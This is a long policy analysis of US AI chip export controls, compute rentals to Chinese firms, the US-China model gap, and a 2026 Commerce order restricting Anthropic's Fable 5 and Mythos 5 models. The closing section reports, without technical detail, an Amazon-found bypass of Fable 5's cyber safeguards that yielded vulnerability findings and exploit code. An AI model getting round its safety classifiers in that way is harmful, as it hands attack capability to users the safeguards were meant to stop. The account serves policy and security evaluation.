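A customer just under the limit would need about ten years to complete the 10²⁶-operation run. But it could train the 32-billion-parameter model from scratch in about six weeks, adapt an open-weight model in hours, or run a small commercial service. At 20% of their rated 16-bit speed, 758 H100s could generate about 16 billion tokens a day with a model that has 400 billion active parameters. That would be enough for a million customers each using 10,000 tokens a day, but far too little for the largest Chinese companies.

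The threshold is therefore low enough to stop a frontier training run in one data centre without requiring licences for most universities and small businesses. It is less suited to limiting research, because many experiments need only a few hundred chips each and can run at separate sites.

### Hard cases

If Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary rents 5,000 H100s in Japan, the headquarters test applies to its parent in Hangzhou, and the supplier needs a licence. Incorporation in the Cayman Islands would not change this. But a developer that moves its head office from Beijing to Singapore and has no Chinese parent seems to fall outside the test, even if most of its engineers remain in China. A careful supplier should ask about Chinese investors with a minority stake, but that stake does not make the company a Chinese subsidiary.

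The Malaysian lease reported in 2025 would be harder to judge. Local directors and an offshore parent can conceal the real owner, and the data centre's operator may have little reason to look further, except that under the rule ignoring obvious signs can count as knowledge. An operator that asks sensible questions but gets convincing lies may not have broken any rule.

A reseller adds another company between the data centre and the people using its chips. Suppose a Thai data centre leases 2,000 H100s to a Singapore firm, which divides the time among its own customers, including a Chinese AI company that takes most of it. Indirect access counts, so a supplier that knows about the Chinese customer needs a licence. The Thai operator may see only the Singapore firm. It could demand a list of the firm's customers, but the firm might refuse for commercial reasons or leave some out.

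A customer could also stay just below the threshold at each of several data centres. Ninety-four servers with eight H100s each come to about 11.9 million TPP, and a Chinese developer who rented that much in each of 41 data centres would have enough chips for the 90-day run. BIS anticipated this and adds up the compute in linked data centres, meaning those that operate as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. A training run split across many sites would probably need such links, but separate experiments would not, so the developer might run a set of them at each site without exceeding the limit anywhere. Each operator would know about its own lease, and perhaps only the customer would know the total.

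BIS's explanation also leaves unclear whether several Chinese customers in one data centre count together, since it refers to compute for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Ten start-ups with 100 H100s each would exceed the limit if BIS adds them up, but each could rent 750 if BIS counts them separately. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest, and expects companies to comment to BIS on the threshold and the method of aggregation.

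The exemption for commercial recommender systems may be the easiest part to abuse. These systems choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, and BIS considers them less dangerous than advanced AI models. But a company that rents 20,000 H100s to recommend videos could instead use them for the 10²⁶-operation run and finish in less than five months. To detect this, the operator would have to inspect the customer's software or infer its purpose from how it uses the chips.

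A renter that only needs to serve users can also choose weaker cards that fall outside the controlled entries 3A090 and 4A090. Section 744.24 does not cover those cards.

### Checking where chips are and who uses them

BIS has few people to check any of this abroad. In 2023 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Center for New American Security. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether BIS has the capacity to enforce the new rule. Each licence application will also take staff time, and BIS has to deal with existing rentals before the February deadline.

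A trusted server could roughly locate a chip by timing its reply to a message. The chip signs the reply with a secret key so that another machine cannot answer for it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China, whose nearest province is almost twice as far. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be congested or the cable may take a roundabout route.

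Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced earlier that year, would require some form of location verification for advanced chips. Compulsory checks would help inspectors notice when a cluster in Malaysia stopped responding, but would do little against a smuggler who already expected to lose Nvidia's support and kept the chips offline. They might also reduce legal sales, since Chinese regulators cited American proposals for tracking chips when they questioned Nvidia about the H20.

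Location checks don't detect renting, because a rented chip is where its owner said it would be. To monitor rentals, BIS would need contracts, payment records and the identities of the people logging in, and only the data centre has most of these. BIS can more easily compel American cloud companies to hand over such records than a small operator in Indonesia, which is one practical reason for exempting US-headquartered firms. The exemption also gives those firms an advantage over local ones.

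BIS has left one gap in its authority over corporate groups for diplomatic or administrative reasons rather than technical ones. A rule published in September 2025 would extend restrictions on listed companies to certain affiliates that BIS has not named. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) postpones the rule until January 10, 2027. Until then, a new Megaspeed subsidiary would not automatically face its parent's restrictions. Suppliers would still have reason to suspect it, and they would need a licence anyway to send it advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand.

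### Objections to the rule

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). But BIS can license both H200 sales and large rentals.

Data-centre companies have a reasonable complaint about timing. They signed leases and built facilities while the published position of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was that renting out compute was not subject to its rules. In May 2026, BIS (2026) told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop ongoing use if they otherwise complied with the regulations. Six months later it gave many of them 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's claims about the legality of earlier deals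 "significant but contestable". BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, but the rule already applies.

Malaysia and Singapore built large data-centre industries partly by serving foreign customers, and the rule makes local companies wait for permission that American ones do not need. BIS also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. To avoid these penalties, the governments of the five named countries would have to police conduct that may be legal at home. Singapore said in 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, though it would act against companies that used deception. It had already charged three men with fraud over shipments of servers. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for exports and transshipments of American AI chips.

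These efforts make the country list harder to justify if it is meant to reward cooperation. It makes more sense as a response to where the trade has gone, since Megaspeed and its affiliates operated in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Smugglers can move to countries that are not on the list, and BIS would then have to add those countries, as the rule allows the commerce secretary to do. Moving would help renters less, because section 744.24 applies to overseas data centres wherever they are.

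China's Commerce Ministry warned on November 17 that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The data-center chip rule took effect two days later.

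## Whether the chip controls have widened the US lead

The limits on buying and renting chips are meant to lengthen the American lead in AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that they are about AI, not semiconductors, so counting chips cannot settle whether they work. The United States could have many times China's compute but only slightly better models, and fewer factories and offices that use them. Since the first controls in 2022, the gap in compute has probably widened, but the best Chinese models have usually stayed less than a year behind. Which country uses AI more depends on how use is measured.

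### The gap in compute

Published estimates of the American advantage range from about 6:1 to more than 100:1, mostly because they compare different things. Epoch AI's customs estimate, described earlier, counts chips by location and gives about 7:1. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts everything Chinese companies can use, including smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Its total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), compared with about 20 million made by the leading chip designers worldwide.

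Annual output is far more lopsided. In Senate testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Feith cited IFP's estimate that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. An earlier IFP forecast compared what each country would acquire in 2026 if Washington banned all sales to China and nobody smuggled chips.

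| Comparison | US advantage |
|---|---|
| Compute in the US and compute available to Chinese firms, before stricter enforcement (Rhodium Group) | 6 to 1 |
| Compute located in each country (Epoch AI) | 7 to 1 |
| Compute acquired in 2026, with no US sales and no smuggling (IFP) | 31 to 1 |
| US output and Huawei's output in 2026 (Hudson Institute) | 43 to 1, up to 111 to 1 |

The ratios in the lower half of the table describe what the controls might achieve if Chinese companies had no other source of chips, but they have had several. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000.

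Trade statistics from 2026 suggest that smuggling continued on a large scale. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it ships the product next, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that the server imports China reported from Taiwan were worth 75 times the server exports Taiwan reported to China. The servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, about the price of a server full of restricted chips, whereas eight of the RTX cards that Nvidia can legally sell to China would cost less than $100,000.

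The same analysts believe that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China despite the restrictions. If that figure includes cooling, it would be enough to power about 1.1 million H100s, or 750,000 B200s, which together would be as fast as 1.7 million H100s. Their estimate is well above Epoch's median, but it covers a later period and relies partly on private data. Estimates of smuggling are too uncertain to establish whether the overall ratio is five or eight. Its direction is clearer, because the American share of new compute rose in the first half of 2026.

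### The gap in the best models

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long Chinese developers take to match an American model's score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, shows how rough such a measurement is. It scored 144.6, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini from April, which implies a lag of seven and a half months. But Epoch's margin of error runs from 141.0 to 147.2. The lower figure matches an OpenAI model from January and the upper one is just short of xAI's Grok 4 from July, so the real lag could have been anywhere from five to ten months.

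The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 with its own set of benchmarks and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. The department also runs the export controls, but CAISI's estimate is close to Epoch's average.

The delay may have shortened during 2026. Epoch AI finds that since January the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, although Epoch was not comparing countries. The gap in capability hardly shrank. At the end of 2025 the best Chinese model was about nine points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the index, and a four-month delay in 2026 corresponded to eight points. When models improve faster, a follower can cut its delay nearly in half and still be almost as far behind in capability.

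Percentage gaps in scores are even easier to misread, because they don't measure how long the follower needs to catch up. Stanford's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). On Epoch's index, GPT-5.2 beat DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 5%, which also sounds like near parity.

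The strongest recent case for parity with US models is Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, so an outside ranking is more useful. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third on its index, behind those two American models. Four months later, the analyst Dan Wang still put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

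All these measurements compare only released models. American developers also have stronger unreleased models, and less is known about what Chinese developers have not released.

For a compute advantage of seven to one, the formula and growth rates used earlier predict a lag of about nine months, close to what Epoch and CAISI measured. The agreement may be a coincidence, since one of those growth rates is assumed. The national ratio may also be the wrong input. Epoch's tentative figures imply that GPT-5 took 16 times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released three months later, and a ratio of 16 would predict a lag of about a year.

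AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that no single developer has all of its country's chips. It estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If Beijing gave one developer most of China's chips, the gap between US and Chinese models could shrink even if the ratio of US to Chinese compute stayed the same.

### The gap in use

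There is no standard measure of how much an economy uses AI. Tao reports that an official Chinese survey body estimated that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026. That is about half the population, but the figure includes people who tried a chatbot once.

Programmers have taken up Chinese models quickly. The Atlantic Council reports that Chinese open-source models went from 1.2% to 30% of use during 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. The Council treats this as a share of global AI use, which overstates their share because OpenRouter's data excludes people who use ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The leading American AI companies still earn far more than their Chinese competitors, partly because companies earn nothing when people download their models for free.

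In other comparisons, the leader depends on the kind of product. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as dominant in connected devices, the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in cloud computing and digital services, and the two sides' models as at parity. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reports survey results that favoured China in the use of AI in the physical world.

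The controls may have widened the US lead in models while narrowing its lead in use. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, industry constraints and Beijing's priorities have both led Chinese developers to compete on things other than frontier performance. A company that cannot afford to serve a huge model has good reason to build a cheap one, and cheap models spread. American chips and cloud services help by giving Chinese models a platform abroad, as Bresnick (2026) describes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. Chip rules aimed at Chinese customers do little to stop a customer in Brazil, for example, from running a Chinese model.

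### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group's December 2026 projections cover only compute. They compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is. Rhodium considers both slow and rapid expansion of Chinese chip production under each of the two policies described earlier, transactional and strict.

The table gives Rhodium's ratios. The percentages, which follow from them, express the compute available to Chinese firms as a share of American compute.

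| US policy | 2027 | 2030, slow Chinese expansion | 2030, rapid Chinese expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 (14%) | 5 to 1 (20%) | 3 to 1 (33%) |
| Strict | 12 to 1 (8%) | 17 to 1 (6%) | 5 to 1 (20%) |

Under the transactional policy, the ratio rises from 6 to a peak of 7 in 2027 and then falls, even if Chinese factories do badly, because Chinese firms' access to compute grows faster than the American total. The ratio probably rises at first because the policy still requires Washington to stop smuggling and unregulated renting.

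If American compute is the same in either case, the doubling from 6 to 12 under strict enforcement means Chinese firms would otherwise get half their compute through channels Washington can close. Renting probably accounts for much of that half, because Washington cannot seize chips already in China. Before the November rule, Chinese companies were on course to rent the equivalent of a million H100s abroad in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report.

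Rapid expansion of Chinese production would cut the American compute lead in 2030 from 17 times to 5 times under the strict policy, and from 5 times to 3 times under the transactional one. The added Chinese compute is similar in both cases, at about 14% and 13% of the American total. The ratio falls more under strict enforcement because Chinese firms start with so little compute. A looser American policy would add about as much Chinese compute as rapid expansion.

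Huawei's output in 2026 is 1–2% of America's. For rapid expansion to add 14% of the American total by 2030, Chinese chipmakers would have to raise their output roughly tenfold relative to American output, which would also be growing.

If Alibaba rents chips in Virginia, Rhodium seems to count them in its ratio both as compute in the United States and as compute available to a Chinese firm, which matters for the transactional policy. Rhodium leaves American companies' data centres in Europe and Asia out of the American figure. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much compute American developers have compared with Chinese ones.

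### Chinese chip production

Critics say the controls have spurred China to build the chip industry they were meant to prevent. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that American policy gained the US time, but argues that it also pushed Chinese businesses to build an ecosystem free of Western influence. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long held a similar view.

Before the controls, Chinese developers had little interest in domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* examined 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips appeared in January 2024. That year Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China.

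Chinese developers are now planning to use Huawei chips. DeepSeek reportedly intends to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). Feith says a related chip, the 950PR, is still slower than Nvidia's 2022 H100. If the same is true of the 950DT, the data centre would have less than a tenth of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, but still enough for several 10²⁶-operation training runs at once.

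The Chinese government aims to reach 9,800 exaflops of computing capacity by 2030 and plans to invest $532 billion over five years. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second, so at 16-bit precision the target equals about 10 million H100s. That is half the capacity that the leading chip designers had supplied worldwide when ChinaTalk made its estimate.

Huawei's output remains small next to Nvidia's. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately assumed a very optimistic 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would have produced only 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, and that figure would fall to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia is making more chips and each one is faster. But if Huawei doubles its production every year, it may still be able to supply the Chinese army even as it falls further behind Nvidia.

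Some of that "domestic" output was made abroad. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that Huawei obtained about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, from TSMC through a Chinese proxy company. RAND estimates that their combined computing power equals that of about a million H100s. Estimating Chinese factories' output from Huawei's sales in those years would therefore give too high a figure.

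For chips that SMIC makes itself, output depends heavily on yield, the share of dies that work. If the yield falls from 80% to 40%, a factory has to process twice as many wafers to get the same number of working dies. Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes yields for AI chips, which is probably one reason IFP's highest estimate of Huawei's output is more than twice its lowest.

Memory is another limit. The 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped just before the controls would supply about 875,000 processors at eight stacks each. Once Huawei uses up such stockpiles, it needs Chinese or smuggled memory, and Anthropic says China cannot yet make these stacks on a large scale.

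Anthropic cites Chinese programmes that predate the controls, including a national chip fund started in 2014 and Made in China 2025, a plan for advanced manufacturing started in 2015. These show that Beijing wanted China to make its own chips, but they don't show that DeepSeek or Alibaba wanted to use them, and the figures on training hardware suggest that both companies were happy with Nvidia. The controls brought customers to Huawei, which industrial policy had failed to do.

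Those customers cannot raise Huawei's output while lithography and memory limit it, so IFP is probably right that selling American chips would do little to slow China's own programme in the next few years. The critics have the stronger case over a decade.

### DeepSeek as evidence

The debate over the controls intensified after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 was comparable to OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek had trained it with far less compute. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* recounts that many took this to refute the premise of the controls, that frontier AI requires huge numbers of the best chips. The Cairo Review's essay cites the two models as proof that Chinese firms could build advanced AI despite the controls.

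Comparing R1 with Grok 3 strongly favours this reading. In Epoch's data, R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and scored 139.3. A month later, xAI released Grok 3, which took nearly 90 times as many operations and scored 138.7.

Supporters of the controls answered that DeepSeek had succeeded despite a shortage. According to the same essay, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called DeepSeek over-hyped and said that with unlimited compute it "might become a closer competitor". His remark is hard to test, since almost any developer would do better with unlimited compute.

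R1 was a poor test of the controls. DeepSeek said it had trained V3, the model R1 was built on, on Nvidia's H800, which Chinese companies could buy without a licence until October 2023. At the efficiency assumed in earlier examples, V3's 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations would take 90 days on about 1,100 H800s. The rules were not designed to keep a Chinese company from getting that many chips. R1 did show that a frontier developer's methods could matter more than a large difference in the size of the final training run, as Grok 4 did again that summer.

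Later results fit neither camp's view very well. In January 2025, R1 was less than two points behind OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model that was perhaps not the best American one. By December, DeepSeek-V3.2 was more than nine points behind Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek had not kept pace, although many had expected it to after R1. But it did not drop out, and Moonshot and Alibaba produced models at least as good as DeepSeek's. Three Chinese companies would probably not be within a year of the frontier if R1 had been a fluke.

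### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers say a lack of chips holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that bans on chip shipments were the company's problem and that money never had been. According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese developers name compute as a main constraint, blame export controls for the shortage, and worry about falling further behind. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of American chip supplies "huge, really huge", and dismissed the idea that importing the chips would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency.

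Anthropic chose these quotations to support its own policy, and the speakers had motives too. An executive may exaggerate a shortage to persuade Washington to relax the rules, or to explain disappointing results to investors. An admission of weakness is stronger evidence when it is made to a newspaper that normally plays that weakness down. The industry expert Xiang Ligang told the state-run Global Times that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time", as Tao reports. He blamed the cost of large training clusters, but thought China could match or beat America at making AI cheap and widely available.

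Chen Jing, another expert Tao quotes, said Huawei's and Cambricon's chips could already handle much of the work of running models. His view is compatible with the executives' complaints, because switching to a new chip is easier for running an existing model than for training a frontier one.

### The missing comparison

Even an accurate measurement of the gap would not show how the controls affected it, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been with free access to American chips. Epoch's comparison begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it cannot show how the gap changed when they took effect. American companies also greatly increased their spending during this period, which would have widened the gap in compute under any export policy.

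The most obvious rival explanation is that Chinese companies have less money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the Chinese shortage of compute to limited capital as well as to export controls. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. France is a rough comparison, because French companies can buy Nvidia's best chips. In May 2025, Medium 3 from the French developer Mistral scored 134.9 on Epoch's index, against 139.4 for a model Alibaba had released the month before. Access to chips is clearly not enough on its own, but China has far more AI engineers and capital than France, so it would probably have made better use of the same access.

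Prices suggest that the controls matter as well. Chinese companies bid the price of H200 servers to three times the previous year's level, which they would not have done if they lacked only money. The American rules were not the only cause of the increase, because Beijing was also reluctant to admit H200s.

Analysts have also estimated what looser controls would do. IFP estimated that if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chip, the American advantage in compute acquired during 2026 would fall from 31:1 to less than 4:1. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that H200 sales at the legal maximum would raise China's total processing power more than 250% above its projected level for 2026. Both calculations show how much licences could add to China's compute if Chinese buyers took everything on offer. Beijing held back H200 imports, so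 relaxing the American restriction had much less effect than the calculations allowed for.

The narrow gap between models has several possible explanations too. Smuggled and rented chips may have weakened the controls. Chinese developers may be more efficient, or they may have trained on American models' outputs, a practice called distillation. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in 2026, but analysts quoted in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) did not think distillation was the only explanation.

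The next year may help separate these explanations. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as chip controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect together. The size of that gap alone would not show which measure caused it, but comparing Chinese developers with one another could help. If chip controls are the cause, developers that rented most of their compute abroad should fall behind those with their own chips in the months after February 17, 2027, when existing data centres will need licences. If all of them slip equally, losing access to American models' outputs is a likelier cause. If none slip, either compute matters less than American officials think or the renting has continued, and the price of rented chips in Southeast Asia would help show which.

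Figures on training compute would help show whether Chinese developers use compute more efficiently than American ones. If they reach a given score with much less compute than American developers needed at about the same time, their methods are better or they are learning from other models. Testers could distinguish between these explanations by using new kinds of problems for which no American model's answers were available to copy.

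Huawei's order book would be the best evidence on whether American chip sales hold back China's self-reliance. If Huawei sells every chip it can make even when H200s are available, American sales do not hold it back. If its chips go unsold when H200s arrive, Huang is right that Nvidia can take its customers. This cannot be tested for now, because Beijing limits H200 imports and Chinese companies cannot freely choose between Nvidia and Huawei.

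## When use of a model counts as an export

The chip rules restrict what a developer needs to build a model. The Commerce Department can also try to restrict the finished model, a step that takes effect much faster. It first did this in June 2026, by requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two of Anthropic's models. It withdrew the requirement 18 days later without settling whether the department had the power to impose it.

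### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked like preparation for a cyberattack, along with many harmless requests that resembled them. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend software. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

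At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to have a licence to export, reexport or transfer either model, or to let any foreign person use one, even its own employee in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not.

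In US export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. A company that sells hosted access may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but it can't determine nationality from these. An Indian engineer on a work visa in Texas looks the same to the company as an American colleague. Business accounts are harder still, because an American company may have many foreign employees. With more time, Anthropic could perhaps have asked every user for a passport, but it had only one evening, so it disabled both models for everyone.

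In theory, Anthropic could still apply for licences. But an exporter normally applies for a licence to send a known item to a known recipient, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people had access.

### Two accounts of the bypass

Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want the model shut down.

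The administration's account comes mostly from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, whose position Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said the bypass could give users a working cyber weapon. According to him, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly used export controls after the company refused.

Anthropic replied on June 12 that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. By then Anthropic had given the same tasks to other models, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write that code, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the reported bypass gave foreign users only what they could already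 get from other models.

Anthropic ran those tests itself, and the government has not published its own evidence. A minor finding can also matter if the same trick works on more dangerous requests. Anthropic distinguishes narrow bypasses from universal ones, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It said nobody had found a universal bypass for Fable. Outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours looking. But Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually, and officials could reasonably worry about what a bypass might lead to, as well as what it had already produced.

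More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. They know the subject well, but many also use such models at work and had just lost access to two of the best ones.

The government's quarrel with Anthropic makes its motives for the export order harder to judge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. A divided appeals court panel has since ruled for the Pentagon in that separate dispute, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*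 found no clear reason for singling out Anthropic. But two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to hold back its newest model, which suggests that they were worried about hacking regardless of their view of Anthropic.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. Because he approved whole organisations, they did not have to check their employees' nationalities. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

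Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first, while Fable 5 stayed blocked. That order makes some sense, because Commerce knew who would be using Mythos, whereas Fable was open to strangers who might get around its safeguards. But read literally, the letter let Anthropic's foreign researchers use Mythos and not Fable, even though Fable was the more restricted version.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments that Anthropic had made: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic fails to meet them or if circumstances change. The commitments are loose enough that the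 two sides could easily disagree about whether Anthropic has kept them.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable's users are told and an older model answers instead. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so a fix that the government obtained through export law also inconveniences American users.

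According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. If CAISI considered the old ones that strong, it is harder to see why Commerce needed an emergency order. The politics of the reversal, including the role of an alleged link to China, are also unclear, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

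Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. Sacks would presumably score it higher, so someone independent would still need to apply the scale.

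### Weights, outputs and use

Commerce could try to control a model's weights, particular outputs, or any use of the model. The choice determines who needs a licence and how strong the legal case for the control is.

| What Commerce controls | What would need a licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sending the file abroad, or giving a foreign employee access to it | Does not affect ordinary users |
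| Particular outputs | Giving a foreign user, for example, working attack code | Commerce has to identify the controlled item that the output helps someone make or use |
| Any use | Answering any request from a foreign user | The user receives neither the weights nor the source code |

A control on weights fits export law best, but it would have done little about the reported bypass because Fable's users never receive its weights. It would mostly have affected foreign researchers at Anthropic, including some who might be needed to repair the safeguards. Rozenshtein thinks a lasting control of this kind would also make it very hard for American AI companies to employ foreign talent.

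The case for controlling outputs rests on the definition of technology, which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggests that this could cover answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack. If Fable gave a Russian intelligence officer working attack code, Commerce could argue that Anthropic had exported technology. But if a German lawyer asked Fable to shorten a contract, the answer would contain no such information. A control on outputs would therefore justify blocking certain answers, which Fable's classifiers were already supposed to do. It could support a ban on all foreign use only if the classifiers were too unreliable, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

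Lutnick does not make this argument in his letter, which imposes the licence requirement on the two models by name. Mayer Brown notes that the letter does not identify any controlled item that the models are necessary to develop, produce or use. Commerce was apparently claiming control over any use of the models.

### The provisions Commerce cited

The letter cites one regulation and one statute. The regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence for an item subject to the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk that it will be diverted to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. A model that can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities would interest an intelligence agency. But the order applied to everyone from Canadian programmers to Japanese hospitals, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using this provision so broadly.

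Commerce could reply that diversion happens through third countries. A Chinese agency could pay someone in Brazil to open an account, just as smugglers buy servers through Malaysia. This is a reasonable argument for checking foreign customers more carefully, but it does not explain why the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, or why it left out American citizens, whom an intelligence agency could also pay.

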